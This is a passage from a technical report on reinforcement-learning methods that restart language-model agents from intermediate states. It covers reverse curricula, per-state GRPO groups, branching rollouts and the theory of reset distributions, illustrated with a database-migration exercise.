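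An agent that is reliable except at one or two hard steps falls between these cases. It can practise most of the task from mixed starts, and the schedule only has to control how often it starts near the hard steps.

### A separate schedule for each task

Tasks differ in length and difficulty, so a schedule that suits one may be too fast for another. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi et al., 2025) adjusts the prefix separately for each problem. Its method, AdaBack, also works on written solutions. It keeps a lower and an upper limit, initially 0 and 1, on the share of each problem's solution to reveal.

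1. Draw a share at random between the limits, reveal that much of the solution, and let the model write eight continuations.
2. If their average reward is below 0.5, raise the lower limit to this share, so that the model gets more help next time.
3. Otherwise, lower the upper limit to this share and set the lower limit back to 0.

On a 40-step task, the method might start the agent after step 32, where it succeeds, then after step 12, where it fails, and then at a point between the two. This search finds a useful start much faster than stepping back one step at a time. With a probability of 10%, AdaBack reveals none of the solution, so the model has to attempt the whole problem. Without these complete attempts, the model learned more slowly and got too little practice at solving problems on its own.

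As written, the rule never raises the upper limit again, so one lucky group could leave a problem with too little help. If the true success rate is 20%, a group of eight reaches an average of 0.5 in 5.6% of cases.

AdaBack did best on a synthetic task that resembles the cliff walk. Random guessing gets all 16 steps of this task right once in 65,536 attempts. With AdaBack, a 1-billion-parameter model learned the task in under 700 training iterations. Ordinary reinforcement learning never got beyond the small reward for using the correct format, and R3 took more than 16,000 iterations to reach 0.8 of the full reward.

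On real mathematics problems, the differences were much smaller. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the benchmarks in order of difficulty.

| Benchmark | R3, 1B model | AdaBack, 1B model | R3, 3B model | AdaBack, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.5 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 73.3 |
| MATH | 7.8 | 9.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 6.6 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

R3 did slightly better on the easiest benchmark and AdaBack on the hardest. Amani and colleagues think R3 benefits on GSM8K because the benchmark's solutions divide cleanly into lines. If they are right, it would be better to start a coding agent between tool calls, where the division is always clean.

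AdaBack gave no benefit when the model could solve nearly all the training problems within a few hundred iterations without it. For the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, adding AdaBack after imitation training gave 70.7%, compared with 72.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Amani and colleagues also cite an earlier study of language models in which moving the start backward brought almost no improvement.

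Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 led to nearly the same final results, although 0.8 and 0.9 slowed the start of training. Large collections of tasks are a bigger problem because the model seldom trains on any one task, so the method has little data for setting that task's schedule and relies on averages over all tasks.

*DiscoDemo* (2026), a robotics paper, sets a much stricter condition for moving the starting point back. It uses 20 demonstrations and gives each its own starting point, which moves back only after the last ten episodes from exactly that point reach 90% success. About half of the episodes begin there, a quarter one step later, an eighth two steps later, and so on. Once the policy can solve half of the demonstrations from their beginnings, all training switches to the task's ordinary starts. Such a high threshold makes sense when simulation takes little compute. For a language-model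 agent trained on groups of eight attempts, 43% of the groups would give no signal by the time the start moved, because all eight attempts would succeed.

### ROME's rollback for tool-using agents

*Let It Flow*, the December 2025 report on ROME, applies the reverse curriculum to agents that use tools. It divides a run into "interaction chunks", each usually ending in a tool call, so a chunk is what this report has called a step. The method begins with a successful run by a stronger model or by the policy itself.

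According to *Let It Flow*, a few decisions largely determine whether a long task succeeds. To find them, the trainer compares the policy's success rates when it starts just before and just after an expert step. If the rate is much lower when it starts before the step, the step is crucial, and the state before it is a *crucial fork*. In the migration, suppose the expert compares the row counts of the two tables as part of step 36. If the policy finishes the task in only 5% of rollouts that start before the comparison but in 70% of those that start after it, comparing the tables is the crucial step.

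Eight rollouts from each state are enough to notice a difference that large, but smaller differences require more. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 30% at the usual significance level requires about 90 rollouts from each state.

**Sequential Rollback** is an ordinary reverse curriculum along the expert run. When the starting point moves back past a crucial step, the success rate drops, and the policy practises that decision until the rate recovers. Li, Wang and He (2026), members of ROME's training team, add in their post *Save, Load and Learn* that the trainer should first verify that the expert run really succeeded. *Let It Flow* gives a reason to check, since a noticeable share of its expert demonstrations passed their tests but contained logical errors.

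Sequential Rollback is slow when the crucial step comes early. Suppose the crucial step is step 5 of 40 and the policy handles the later steps well. Moving the start back one step at a time, with eight rollouts per start, takes 280 rollouts, or about 5,000 steps, before the start reaches step 5. Nearly all of those rollouts succeed, so the policy learns almost nothing from them.

**Parallelized Initialization** avoids this by starting rollouts from several points of the expert run in the same batch, spaced evenly or at random. With eight rollouts from every fifth state in the example, one batch of about 1,440 steps would show that success drops somewhere in the first five steps. The disadvantage is that fewer rollouts start at each fork. The ROME team found this version more efficient overall on its data.

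Even then, every rollout from a hard fork may fail. To still give the policy something to learn from, ROME adds an imitation loss:

L = λ_IL · L_imitation + λ_RL · L_RL.

The imitation term trains the policy to reproduce the expert's steps up to and including the crucial one. The reinforcement-learning term applies to the steps the policy generates from the fork onward. The two weights λ set the balance between these terms.

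If the prefix in a late-fault exercise contains a mistake, whether the policy's own or one that the trainer inserted, applying this loss to the whole prefix teaches the policy to make that mistake. The trainer has to exclude the wrong steps from the loss so that the policy imitates only the repair. ROME's earlier fine-tuning stage similarly ignores any step whose tool call failed, but that would not exclude a wrong edit that produced no error. The Atari method avoids the problem by excluding the whole prefix from the update.

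The evidence for ROME's version consists of training curves on very little data. For Sequential Rollback, the curves cover only the hard task mentioned earlier. The policy started solving that task from the beginning after about 75 training steps. For Parallelized Initialization, the curves cover a small subset of the training data. They show that the policy solved tasks from the beginning more often when trained with restarts than without, including the hardest task in the subset. The curves do not separate the effect of the restarts from that of the imitation loss.

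ROME scored 57.40% on SWE-bench Verified and 24.72% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These scores can't be credited to restarts alone, because its training also included further pre-training, fine-tuning on about a million examples and a new reinforcement-learning objective.

### A schedule for the migration exercise

The published rules differ widely, and most come from games, robots or written mathematics.

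| Method | When the start moves back | Other starts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Florensa and colleagues | Each round, from states with 10–90% success | One third from earlier rounds |
| *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* | At 20% success | A short stretch before the reset point |
| Resnick and colleagues | After a preset number of epochs | All points in the current window |
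| Amani and colleagues | At an average reward of 0.5 | 10% from the beginning |
| *DiscoDemo* | At 90% success over ten episodes | About half from later points |

The following schedule combines them for the migration. The values are reasonable first choices, but nobody has tested the combination on late faults.

The exercise already has six starting points, about as many as Xi and colleagues needed: two after step 36 (one with the list of missing customers, the other with only the row count), one each after steps 34, 31 and 23, and one at the beginning. The trainer first runs eight rollouts from each point, all with the fault. The earliest point with at least two successes becomes the current starting point.

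Out of every eight groups of rollouts, five begin at the current starting point, two at later points that the agent has already mastered, and one at the beginning of the task. All rollouts in a group start at the same point. If there are no later points yet, those two groups also begin at the current starting point.

The trainer has to measure success separately for rollouts with the fault and for rollouts of the clean twin, the version of the task where no rows disappear. An agent that never checks the tables can fail every rollout with the fault and succeed on every clean one. If there are equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 50%, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 and move the starting point backward, even though the agent has made no progress on the fault.

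A fixed success threshold becomes harder to reach as the start moves back, because ordinary errors accumulate. With a 0.97 chance of success at each step, even an agent that handles the fault perfectly completes only about 60% of rollouts from step 23 and 30% from the beginning. A fairer rule is to move the start back when the agent succeeds at least two thirds as often with the fault as without it, provided that its success on the clean twin hasn't fallen. The loss is already visible at the two latest starts, so they have no useful clean twin, and a fixed 50% threshold is enough for them.

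The trainer should base the decision to move the starting point on at least 32 rollouts of each kind. An agent whose true success rate is 30% would reach 50% by luck 19% of the time with eight rollouts, but only 1.4% of the time with 32.

**Step size.** The start moves to the next point on the list. If at most one of the first 16 rollouts with the fault succeeds there, the move was too large, and the trainer inserts a new point halfway. For example, if the start moved from step 31 to step 23, the new point comes after step 27. Because the commands are logged, the trainer can do this without a snapshot for every step. If the success rate later collapses at a point the agent had begun to learn, the start should move forward again.

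Suppose the agent needs 32 groups of eight rollouts at each of the six starting points. If every rollout follows the normal route to the end, training takes about 22,400 steps, compared with about 61,400 for the same number of rollouts from the beginning. Until the starting point has moved back to the beginning, only one rollout in eight starts there, but those rollouts take up about 45% of the steps.

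**When progress stalls at a fork.** The most likely place is the move from the start with the row count to the start after step 34. At the later point, the agent can see that rows are missing. At the earlier one, it has to decide by itself to compare the tables. Inserting more starting points will not help much, because the difficulty lies in a single decision. The trainer can try these remedies in order:

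1. **Check the exercise.** The restore may be incomplete, the fault may not fire, or the state may have become unsolvable. A stronger model or the recorded expert steps should still be able to finish the task from there.
2. **Sample more rollouts.** If the agent succeeds 2% of the time, a group of eight contains a success in 15% of cases and a group of 64 in 73%.
3. **Reveal part of the step.** The trainer can supply the first sentence of the expert's reasoning, such as a remark that the old table should not go before somebody has checked the copy, and let the agent write the rest. It then shortens this help as the agent improves, as AdaBack does with written solutions.
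4. **Imitate the crucial step.** An imitation loss on the table comparison alone, with the prefix excluded, makes the agent more likely to try it. The trainer should remove this loss once some rollouts succeed without help.
5. **Set the task aside.** If none of this works, the trainer can return to the task after the policy has improved on others, and probe its starting points again.

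## Learning from several continuations of the same state

In the migration schedule, all eight rollouts in a group start from the same point. This matters because the trainer scores each rollout against the rest of its group. If the starting points differed, the comparison would partly measure how easy each one was.

### The prefix as context

If the trainer restores the migration after step 34 and two of eight continuations find and repair the loss, the update works as follows.

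1. **Generate.** The model takes the stored conversation as input and writes its own steps from step 35 on.
2. **Score.** The success test checks each final state, which depends on the prefix as well as the continuation.
3. **Compare.** The group's mean return is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has one of −0.58.
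4. **Update.** The trainer makes the tokens in the successful continuations more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. It masks the prefix and all tool results, so they contribute nothing to the loss.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does the same when training models on reasoning problems with partly revealed solutions. It computes the reward on the full sequence, masks the revealed prefix in the gradient, and always evaluates the model without a prefix.

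All eight runs share the prefix and their advantages add up to zero, so an unmasked prefix drops out of the update, but only if it has the same weight in every run. GRPO in its original form averages over each run's tokens, so a prefix token weighs more in a short run than in a long one. A repair takes extra steps, so the successful runs will often be longer. An unmasked prefix would then weigh more in the failed runs, and training would make its steps less likely even if they were good.

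Masking also excludes from the update any decision made before the restart so that, when the agent starts after step 36, the update doesn't train its earlier decision to count the rows.

*Z-1* (2026), a paper on robot policies, compares full masking with a tree in which runs branch off at several points. The tree version masks only the part that all runs share and trains on segments that some of them share. On a task of turning on a tap, both versions beat ordinary GRPO. The tree could reach a higher peak when training stayed stable, but full masking balanced stability and performance better.

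A shared prefix also saves computation. *Prefix Grouper* (2025) describes a way to encode the prefix once per group instead of once per run while producing the same gradients as standard GRPO. With eight continuations of a 34-step conversation, this avoids seven passes over the longest part of the input.

### Why each restart state needs its own group

Ordinary GRPO gives every token of a run the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this from giving the reward only at the end and using the group mean to estimate the value of the initial state alone. When all runs in a group restart from the same state, that state replaces the initial state, so the group mean estimates the policy's success rate from there. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026), which pairs the same prompt with different prefixes, accordingly treats each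 prompt-prefix pair as a separate group.

Suppose a trainer ignores this and puts ten runs in one group. Five start from an easy state, and four of them succeed. The other five start from a hard state, and one succeeds. The table shows each run's return minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Run | Advantage in the mixed group | Advantage among runs from the same start |
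|---|---|---|
| Success from the easy start | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Failure from the easy start | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Success from the hard start | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Failure from the hard start | −0.5 | −0.2 |

In the mixed group, the five easy runs have a total advantage of +1.5 and the five hard runs −1.5, even if the policy did no better or worse than usual from either start. The update therefore favours whatever the policy wrote from the easy start, including useless habits. It also gives a rare success from the hard start no more weight than a routine success from the easy one.

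Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the general formula in *Stratified GRPO*. A run's advantage in the mixed group equals its advantage within its own subgroup plus the subgroup's mean minus the overall mean. In the example, that difference between means is +0.3 or −0.3. They call this difference a bias. Their method, which compares runs within subgroups, beat GRPO by up to 11.3 points on question-answering tasks.

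But Zhu and colleagues' subgroups consist of runs with the same number of web searches, which the agent chooses. Comparing runs only within these subgroups removes the credit for choosing a good number of searches, which may be one reason they blend their advantage with the ordinary one. With restarts, the trainer chooses the state, so comparing only runs from the same state doesn't remove credit for a choice the policy made.

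For the same reason, "bias" is too strong a word for restarts. Adding a constant c to the advantage of every run from state s changes the expected update by

c · E[∇ log π(run | s)] = c · ∇(sum of the probabilities of all runs from s) = c · ∇1 = 0.

The undeserved credit is therefore only noise that averages out over many batches, except, again, when the loss divides by run length. The constant then favours shorter runs from easy starts and longer runs from hard ones, and this effect doesn't average out.

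### How much variance the prefix adds

The size of this noise follows from the law of total variance. For a return R and a restart state s,

Var(R) = E[Var(R | s)] + Var(E[R | s]).

Suppose half of the prefixes lead to states with a success rate of 0.8 and the other half to states with a success rate of 0.2. The overall success rate is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within either kind of state, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each success rate differs from the mean by 0.3, which contributes the remaining 0.3² = 0.09. Comparing runs from the same state removes this 0.09, or 36% of the total.

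The saving also applies when comparing with ordinary runs from the beginning of the task, because the policy writes a different prefix in each run. Its size depends heavily on how much the prefix affects the chance of success. The saving would be 81% with success rates of 0.95 and 0.05, but only 1% with rates of 0.55 and 0.45.

If the baseline is the mean of the other K − 1 runs, the uncertainty in that mean multiplies the variance of the advantage by K / (K − 1). In very small groups, this increase can cancel the variance reduction that the baseline provides.

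| Comparison | Variance of the advantage |
|---|---|
| Eight runs with different prefixes | 0.286 |
| Two runs from the same state | 0.320 |
| Four runs from the same state | 0.213 |
| Eight runs from the same state | 0.183 |

Two continuations of the same state give a noisier training signal than eight ordinary runs. Many continuations of one state reduce this noise but teach the policy about only one situation. A batch therefore needs several restart states and several runs from each.

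The trainer must also decide whether to divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that, with the division, the average size of an advantage is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate p, so groups with moderate success rates dominate. The average is 1.0 at p = 0.5 and 0.44 at p = 0.05. The imbalance is larger without the division, where the averages are 0.5 and 0.095. This favors dividing if the trainer cares about hard starting points.

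Neither choice helps a group in which every run has the same result. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) includes an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model in which different ways of normalizing gave nearly the same curves. The curve was clearly different for a run that stopped drawing prompts with such groups. Choosing good restart states probably matters more than the exact formula.

### VinePPO: continuations as a measure of value

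Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use continuations to find out which steps of an ordinary run helped. They trained models on mathematics, where restoring a state only requires giving the model the first part of its own solution again. The method works like this:

1. The policy writes a complete solution.
2. At each step of that solution, it writes nine extra continuations, and their average return estimates the value of that point.
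3. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and seven of nine after it, its advantage is 4/9, or 0.44.
4. The trainer updates the policy on the original solution and discards the extra continuations.

Sampling several continuations replaces PPO's value network, a second model that predicts the return. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that for most of training, the value network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew toward the end of a solution, while the errors of estimates from sampled continuations shrank. They attribute the growing errors to later steps varying more, while early steps resemble the training data. If the same holds for agents, a value network would be least reliable where late faults occur.

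The method beat PPO, GRPO and several other baselines on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times as fast as PPO did, although each iteration took up to five times as long. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 1.51 times as fast, with iterations taking up to twice as long.

For an agent in a sandbox, the extra continuations take far more computation. Running nine from every state of a 40-step run would take 9 × (40 + 39 + … + 1) = 7,380 steps, about 185 times as many as the run itself. A trainer could practically do this only at a few chosen points.

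### Branching Policy Optimization

*Branching Policy Optimization*, the method of He and colleagues, chooses such points and also trains on the continuations. For each task, it builds a tree of runs:

1. **Run a backbone.** The policy does the whole task once from the beginning.
2. **Choose branch points.** At the start of each step, the program measures the entropy of the model's first token, which is high when the model is unsure what to do. It selects the M steps with the highest entropy, at least 64 tokens apart.
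3. **Branch.** At each selected step, it restores the sandbox and samples K − 1 new actions, continuing each to the end of the task. The backbone's own continuation is the K-th sibling.
4. **Compare siblings.** The advantage of an action at the branch point is its return minus the mean return of the other siblings. If one of four siblings succeeds, its advantage is 1 and that of each failure is −1/3.
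5. **Pass credit back.** Steps before the branch point receive the same advantage, multiplied by 0.95 for each step of distance.
6. **Update.** The trainer applies PPO's clipped loss, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

The program picks the branch points only after the backbone has ended, so it must either save a snapshot at every step or replay the steps up to each branch point. It doesn't mask the prefix, because the policy has just generated it.

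He and colleagues prove that at a given branch state, the sibling comparison equals the true advantage on average, because an action's own return averages to the value of that action and the other siblings' returns average to the value of the state. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the whole update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected return, because the true gradient also depends on how often the agent reaches each state.

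The entropy rule changes those weights. When the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the choice's contribution to the gradient with respect to the difference in their logits is p(1 − p) times the difference in their success rates. Suppose that early in the migration, the policy picks either of two copy scripts with equal probability, and one succeeds 2 percentage points more often. That choice contributes 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. Later, the policy compares the tables only 5% of the time, and doing so raises its success rate from 0 to 0.9. That choice contributes 0.0475 × 0.9 = 0.043, over eight times as much. But the choice of whether to compare the tables has an entropy of 0.20, and the choice of script has an entropy of 0.69, so the rule gives priority to branching at the choice of script.

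The rule is reasonable because siblings sampled at a confident step are nearly identical. With four siblings at the table comparison, 81% of groups would contain no comparison. But the rule tends to skip the decision that a late-fault exercise is meant to train, so a trainer who knows where the fault is should choose the branch point directly.

The tree also gives late steps more weight, because the loss has one term for every occurrence of a step. If every run lasts 25 steps and there are four siblings at each of steps 5, 10, 15 and 20, the first four steps each occur once in the tree and the last six each occur 13 times. This may suit a trainer who wants practice on late steps, but it is a different objective from success on complete runs.

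The proof also assumes that all K siblings are independent samples from the branch state. However, whether a step ranks in the top M by entropy depends on the entropy of later steps in the backbone, and therefore on what the backbone did at that step. Deciding whether to branch when the policy reaches the step, for instance with a fixed entropy threshold, would avoid this dependence.

The other gap is in the credit for earlier steps. Under the proof's assumptions, sibling advantages average to zero at every branch state, good or bad, so they don't show whether the earlier steps were right. Yet when He and colleagues stopped passing credit back, success fell by 1.8 to 2.4 points. Their formulas don't explain why passing credit back helps, or specify what advantage the steps after a branch point receive. To judge an earlier step, the trainer has to compare the states that different steps lead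 to. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) describes a method that does this by averaging several continuations from each of several contexts and comparing the averages.

A biased update can still train a better policy. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three seeds. RLOO is a method related to GRPO that uses the mean reward of the other runs as its baseline.

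| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.3 | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| PPO | 58.2 | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| RLOO | 60.4 | 58.3 | 22.8 |
| GRPO | 62.1 | 60.5 | 24.0 |
| VinePPO | 63.5 | 61.2 | 25.1 |
| Branching Policy Optimization | 67.8 | 66.4 | 29.8 |

The gains over GRPO are 5.7, 5.9 and 5.8 points, well beyond the variation between seeds. With Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, the gain is 4.8 points. The abstract gives a range of 3.6 to 6.1 points over GRPO and RLOO, which matches neither the 4.8 to 5.9 points over GRPO nor the 7.0 to 8.1 points over RLOO in the results.

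The paper is also unclear about how much computation each method used. GRPO had eight runs per task. For the new method, the paper first describes four branch points with one new sibling each, which would make five runs. It then describes a version with four siblings per branch point, counted as 13 runs and subsampled to match GRPO. A third version has seven runs. The main WebShop score, 67.8, is the same as the score in an ablation with about 13 runs. If the main score also came from 13 runs, the comparison with GRPO was uneven.

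The ablation suggests that extra runs explain little of the gain. A version with 13 runs and no branching scored 62.4, or 5.4 points less. The score was 64.8 with two siblings per branch point and 67.9 with eight. Runs that start at a branch point are also shorter than complete ones, so the same number of runs takes fewer steps with branching.

The lead over VinePPO means less because this test gave VinePPO eight complete runs per task and only one extra continuation per run. The original VinePPO used nine continuations at every step.

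Lower variance may not be the main reason for the improvement. The variance of the gradient's size was about half of GRPO's, but that doesn't measure how much the gradient's direction varies. The share of training steps with a usable signal on SWE-bench also rose, from 71% to 94%. Branching at uncertain steps makes it more likely that some siblings succeed and others fail, and a trainer wants the same mix from a restart near a fault. On SWE-bench, the new method reached GRPO's final success rate in 47.6 hours, compared with 74.1 hours for GRPO.

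### SERO and ReTRAIL

Two other systems also return to states that the policy has reached, but use the continuations differently.

| Method | What it restores | What it compares | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | The text of a partial solution | Average success before and after a step | The original run |
| He and colleagues | The sandbox at uncertain steps | Siblings from the same state | The backbone and the siblings |
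| *SERO* | A simulator state from the policy's own run | An expert's continuation with the policy's | The expert's actions, by imitation, beside ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Ye and colleagues | An earlier state that the agent rewinds to | Continuations with the same state and history, plus progress across the task | All continuations, and the notes written at each rewind |

**SERO** addresses groups of runs in which the policy never finds the right behaviour, so comparing its own continuations gives no training signal. It picks a state from a group with at least one failed run, restores it, and lets an expert finish the task. The expert is a planning program on ALFWorld and a program that is given the goal on WebShop. If the expert's return is higher than the policy's from the same state, the policy learns to imitate the expert's actions.

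The gate compares only two single runs, so one chance failure is enough to open it. From a state where the policy succeeds 80% of the time, such a failure occurs in one run out of five on average.

Later actions in the expert's continuation count for less if the policy would have been unlikely to take the earlier ones. Each action has a compatibility score, based on the average probability that the policy gives its tokens, and an action's weight is the product of the scores of the actions before it. If comparing the tables in the migration has a score of 0.3, every repair step after it has a weight of at most 0.3. That limit rises as the policy learns to make the comparison.

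*SERO* adds this imitation loss, with a weight of 0.1, to GraphGPO or HGPO, two methods that assign credit to individual steps. The table gives success rates in percent without and with the addition.

| Model and base method | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GraphGPO | 88.0 → 91.7 | 77.9 → 79.3 |
| 1.5B, HGPO | 87.2 → 90.1 | 73.7 → 77.5 |
| 7B, GraphGPO | 76.3 → 87.5 | 80.5 → 83.7 |
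| 7B, HGPO | 90.9 → 91.4 | 74.5 → 79.6 |

The largest gain is measured against an unusually weak baseline, as the larger GraphGPO model did much worse than the smaller one on unseen tasks. The averages cover three test seeds, so they may not reflect the variation between training runs.

An ablation with the smaller model is more informative about late faults. Imitating only the expert's first action lowered success on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 88.0% to 83.9%. Imitating the whole continuation with equal weights gave 88.3%, and using the compatibility weights instead raised it to 91.7%. A correction may not help a policy much if the policy can't continue from it. In a software task, though, the trainer would first need an expert that can finish the task from the restored state.

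Ye and colleagues trained agents to rewind using a system called ReTRAIL. When an agent abandons an attempt and goes back to an earlier state, the old and new continuations share that state. The system's training method, State-Anchored GRPO, compares their returns and masks the shared prefix. The new continuation also has the agent's note about the abandoned attempt in its context, so a better result may come from the note. A trainer who restores states for a late-fault exercise can avoid this problem by giving every continuation the same context.

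The full advantage has two parts:

A = (normalized progress across the task) + 0.5 × (normalized return within the same-state group).

The first part brings back some of the problem with mixed groups. It compares the final progress of all continuations of a task, and the final progress of a continuation that starts close to the goal includes the progress made in its prefix. If only one continuation starts from a state, the second part is zero and the first part is the only signal.

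The most relevant result for resets is success on complete runs in which the agent could not rewind, where ReTRAIL averaged 71.2% over four text games and simulations, compared with 66.3% for GRPO. ReTRAIL used at most 480 model calls per task and update, while GRPO could use up to 1,440. But GiGPO, an earlier method that compares steps when separate runs happen to reach the same state, reached 71.0% with the same limit as GRPO. When the agents could rewind, ReTRAIL reached 76.8% and GiGPO 70.4%, so nearly all of ReTRAIL's advantage over GiGPO depended on the rewind action.

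## What restarting from off-policy states distorts

Comparing several continuations from the same state gives an unbiased estimate of each action's advantage there, even if the policy would never have reached that state on its own. The advantage depends only on what happens after the restart, so the prefix can come from an expert, an older policy or an editor, as long as the restored state is complete and the update masks the prefix.

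What restarting does change is how much each state counts. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of the expected return η is

∇η = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) · Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s, and d(s) is the share of its steps that the policy spends in s. Restarting changes d but not Q. Suppose 2% of real migrations lose a batch of customers. An agent that starts at step 1 reaches the loss in 37% of those migrations, or 0.7% of all its runs. If it starts after step 31 and half of the rollouts contain the fault, it reaches the loss in 47% of all rollouts, more than sixty times as often. The trainer wants this extra weight on the fault, but it leaves less weight for other states.

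### The mismatch coefficient

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much such a change of weights can matter for the original task. They call the distribution of restart states μ and the distribution of ordinary starts D. The visitation distribution of a policy π that starts from μ is

d_{π,μ}(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s; π, μ).

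This is the share of steps the policy spends in state s, with a discount γ slightly below 1 that gives later steps a little less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

Now suppose training has nearly converged, so that no other policy's actions would gain ε or more on average over the states in d_{π,μ}. If π* is an optimal policy, then

η_D(π*) − η_D(π) ≤ ε / (1 − γ) · ‖d_{π*,D} / d_{π,μ}‖_∞ ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² · ‖d_{π*,D} / μ‖_∞.

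The left side is how far the policy falls short on complete tasks from ordinary starts. The mismatch coefficient, ‖d_{π*,D} / d_{π,μ}‖_∞, divides how often an optimal policy visits each state by how often training visits it. The double bars mean taking the largest of these ratios over all states, which is the ratio for the state that training visits least relative to the optimal policy.

For example, suppose a task has two states, one ordinary and one faulty, and an optimal policy spends 2% of its steps in the faulty one.

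| Training | Steps in the ordinary state | Steps in the faulty state | Mismatch coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starts that seldom reach the fault | 99.9% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Half of the steps at the fault | 50% | 50% | 1.96 |
| Nearly all steps at the fault | 1% | 99% | 98 |
| All steps at the fault | 0% | 100% | unlimited |

In the first row, suppose a better action in the faulty state would gain 0.4. That gain averages only 0.0004 over the training steps, so training seems to have converged, but it averages 0.008 over an optimal policy's steps, twenty times as much. The third row has the opposite problem. A gain of 0.4 in the ordinary state adds only 0.004 to the training average but 0.392 to the average on the real task. By this measure, training almost entirely on faults is worse than rarely training on them.

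The ratio uses the states that an optimal policy would visit, not those the current policy visits. A restart state is therefore useful if a good policy would pass through it, even if the current one seldom does. Even an optimal policy can encounter a stale test runner, but it would not edit the wrong file, so the bound gives no weight to the states that follow that mistake. Those states still matter in practice because no trained policy is optimal.

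Training only from ordinary starts can also stall learning. Kakade and Langford simulated a two-state task in which the policy at first spent 20% of its time in the second state. As the policy improved in the first state, it stayed there more, and the share of time it spent in the second fell as low as one in ten million. The average reward then stayed flat for a very long time, because raising it required learning in the second state.

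The bound is too loose for planning a training run. With γ = 0.98, which corresponds to roughly a 50-step task, 1 / (1 − γ) is 50 and its square is 2,500. Long conversations are also almost never identical, so if every exact conversation counts as a separate state, any set of snapshots covers only a tiny part of what an optimal policy would see. A language model therefore has to generalize from the restart states to similar ones.

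### Theory and experiments on resets

Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, used a given state distribution to learn backward, much as a reverse curriculum does. Their algorithm needs a base distribution for each step, which is a guess at how often a good policy would be in each state at that time. It first chooses the best rule for the last step, then the best rule for the step before with the last one fixed, and so on back to the start. For a task of T steps with returns between 0 and 1, the resulting policy π satisfies

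V_π(s_0) ≥ V_ref(s_0) − T·ε − T·d_var(μ, μ_ref).

V_ref is the value of any reference policy the algorithm could have represented, and ε is the error at each stage. The distance d_var is the sum of the absolute differences between the base distribution and the reference policy's visits, averaged over the steps. If the differences add up to 0.01 at each of 40 steps, the guarantee loses 0.4 of the return, and at 0.025 per step it guarantees nothing. The reference policy doesn't have to be optimal, so a trainer can compare with a good policy that still makes some mistakes. That policy's visits then include the states after those mistakes.

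The trainer can also run the algorithm again, using the first policy's visits as the new base distribution. Bagnell and colleagues note that this never lowers performance. In one of three mazes, it cut the total steps to the goal from 55 to 48, and it changed nothing in the other two. However, the algorithm keeps a separate rule for every step, whereas a language model uses the same weights throughout, so training it from earlier starts can damage what it learned from later ones.

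In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) studied what an algorithm can learn when it can return to any state it has already seen in training, but the finished policy has to work without resets. They assume low *coverability*, meaning that at each step one fixed distribution covers the visits of every policy up to a moderate factor. They prove that an algorithm with resets can then learn from a reasonable number of episodes if its set of candidate value functions includes the optimal one. The best earlier guarantees without resets needed much stronger assumptions. Resets help because the algorithm can take the same action from the same state several times and average the results.

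This algorithm is too slow to run on large problems. A second one, RVFS, is computationally efficient but needs a stronger coverage condition and further assumptions about the value functions. The guarantees apply to states reached by some earlier run, not to states made up by an editor. They also don't extend to GRPO, which works quite differently from both algorithms.

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tests resets on language models. The method picks a random text from a dataset, cuts it at a random point and lets the policy write the rest. A learned reward model scores the result, with a penalty for moving too far from the initial fine-tuned model, and PPO updates the policy. The paper also proves that a version with a different update rule produces a policy that does about as well as any policy whose behaviour the dataset covers. Coverage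 again means a limit on the ratio between two visitation distributions.

With a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human one 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for ordinary PPO. They also varied the share of training runs that began from a reset:

| Runs from a reset | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.7% |
| 25% | 61.7% |
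| 50% | 66.5% |
| 75% | 64.3% |
| 100% | 68.5% |

These figures come from one training seed and 600 summaries each, so differences of two or three points mean little. Still, training entirely from resets did not hurt the model on complete summaries. This was an easy case because summaries had at most 53 tokens and the initial model had already learned to imitate the human summaries that the prefixes came from. An agent that starts after 40 steps of another model's work is much further from its own behaviour.

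### States that no run would reach

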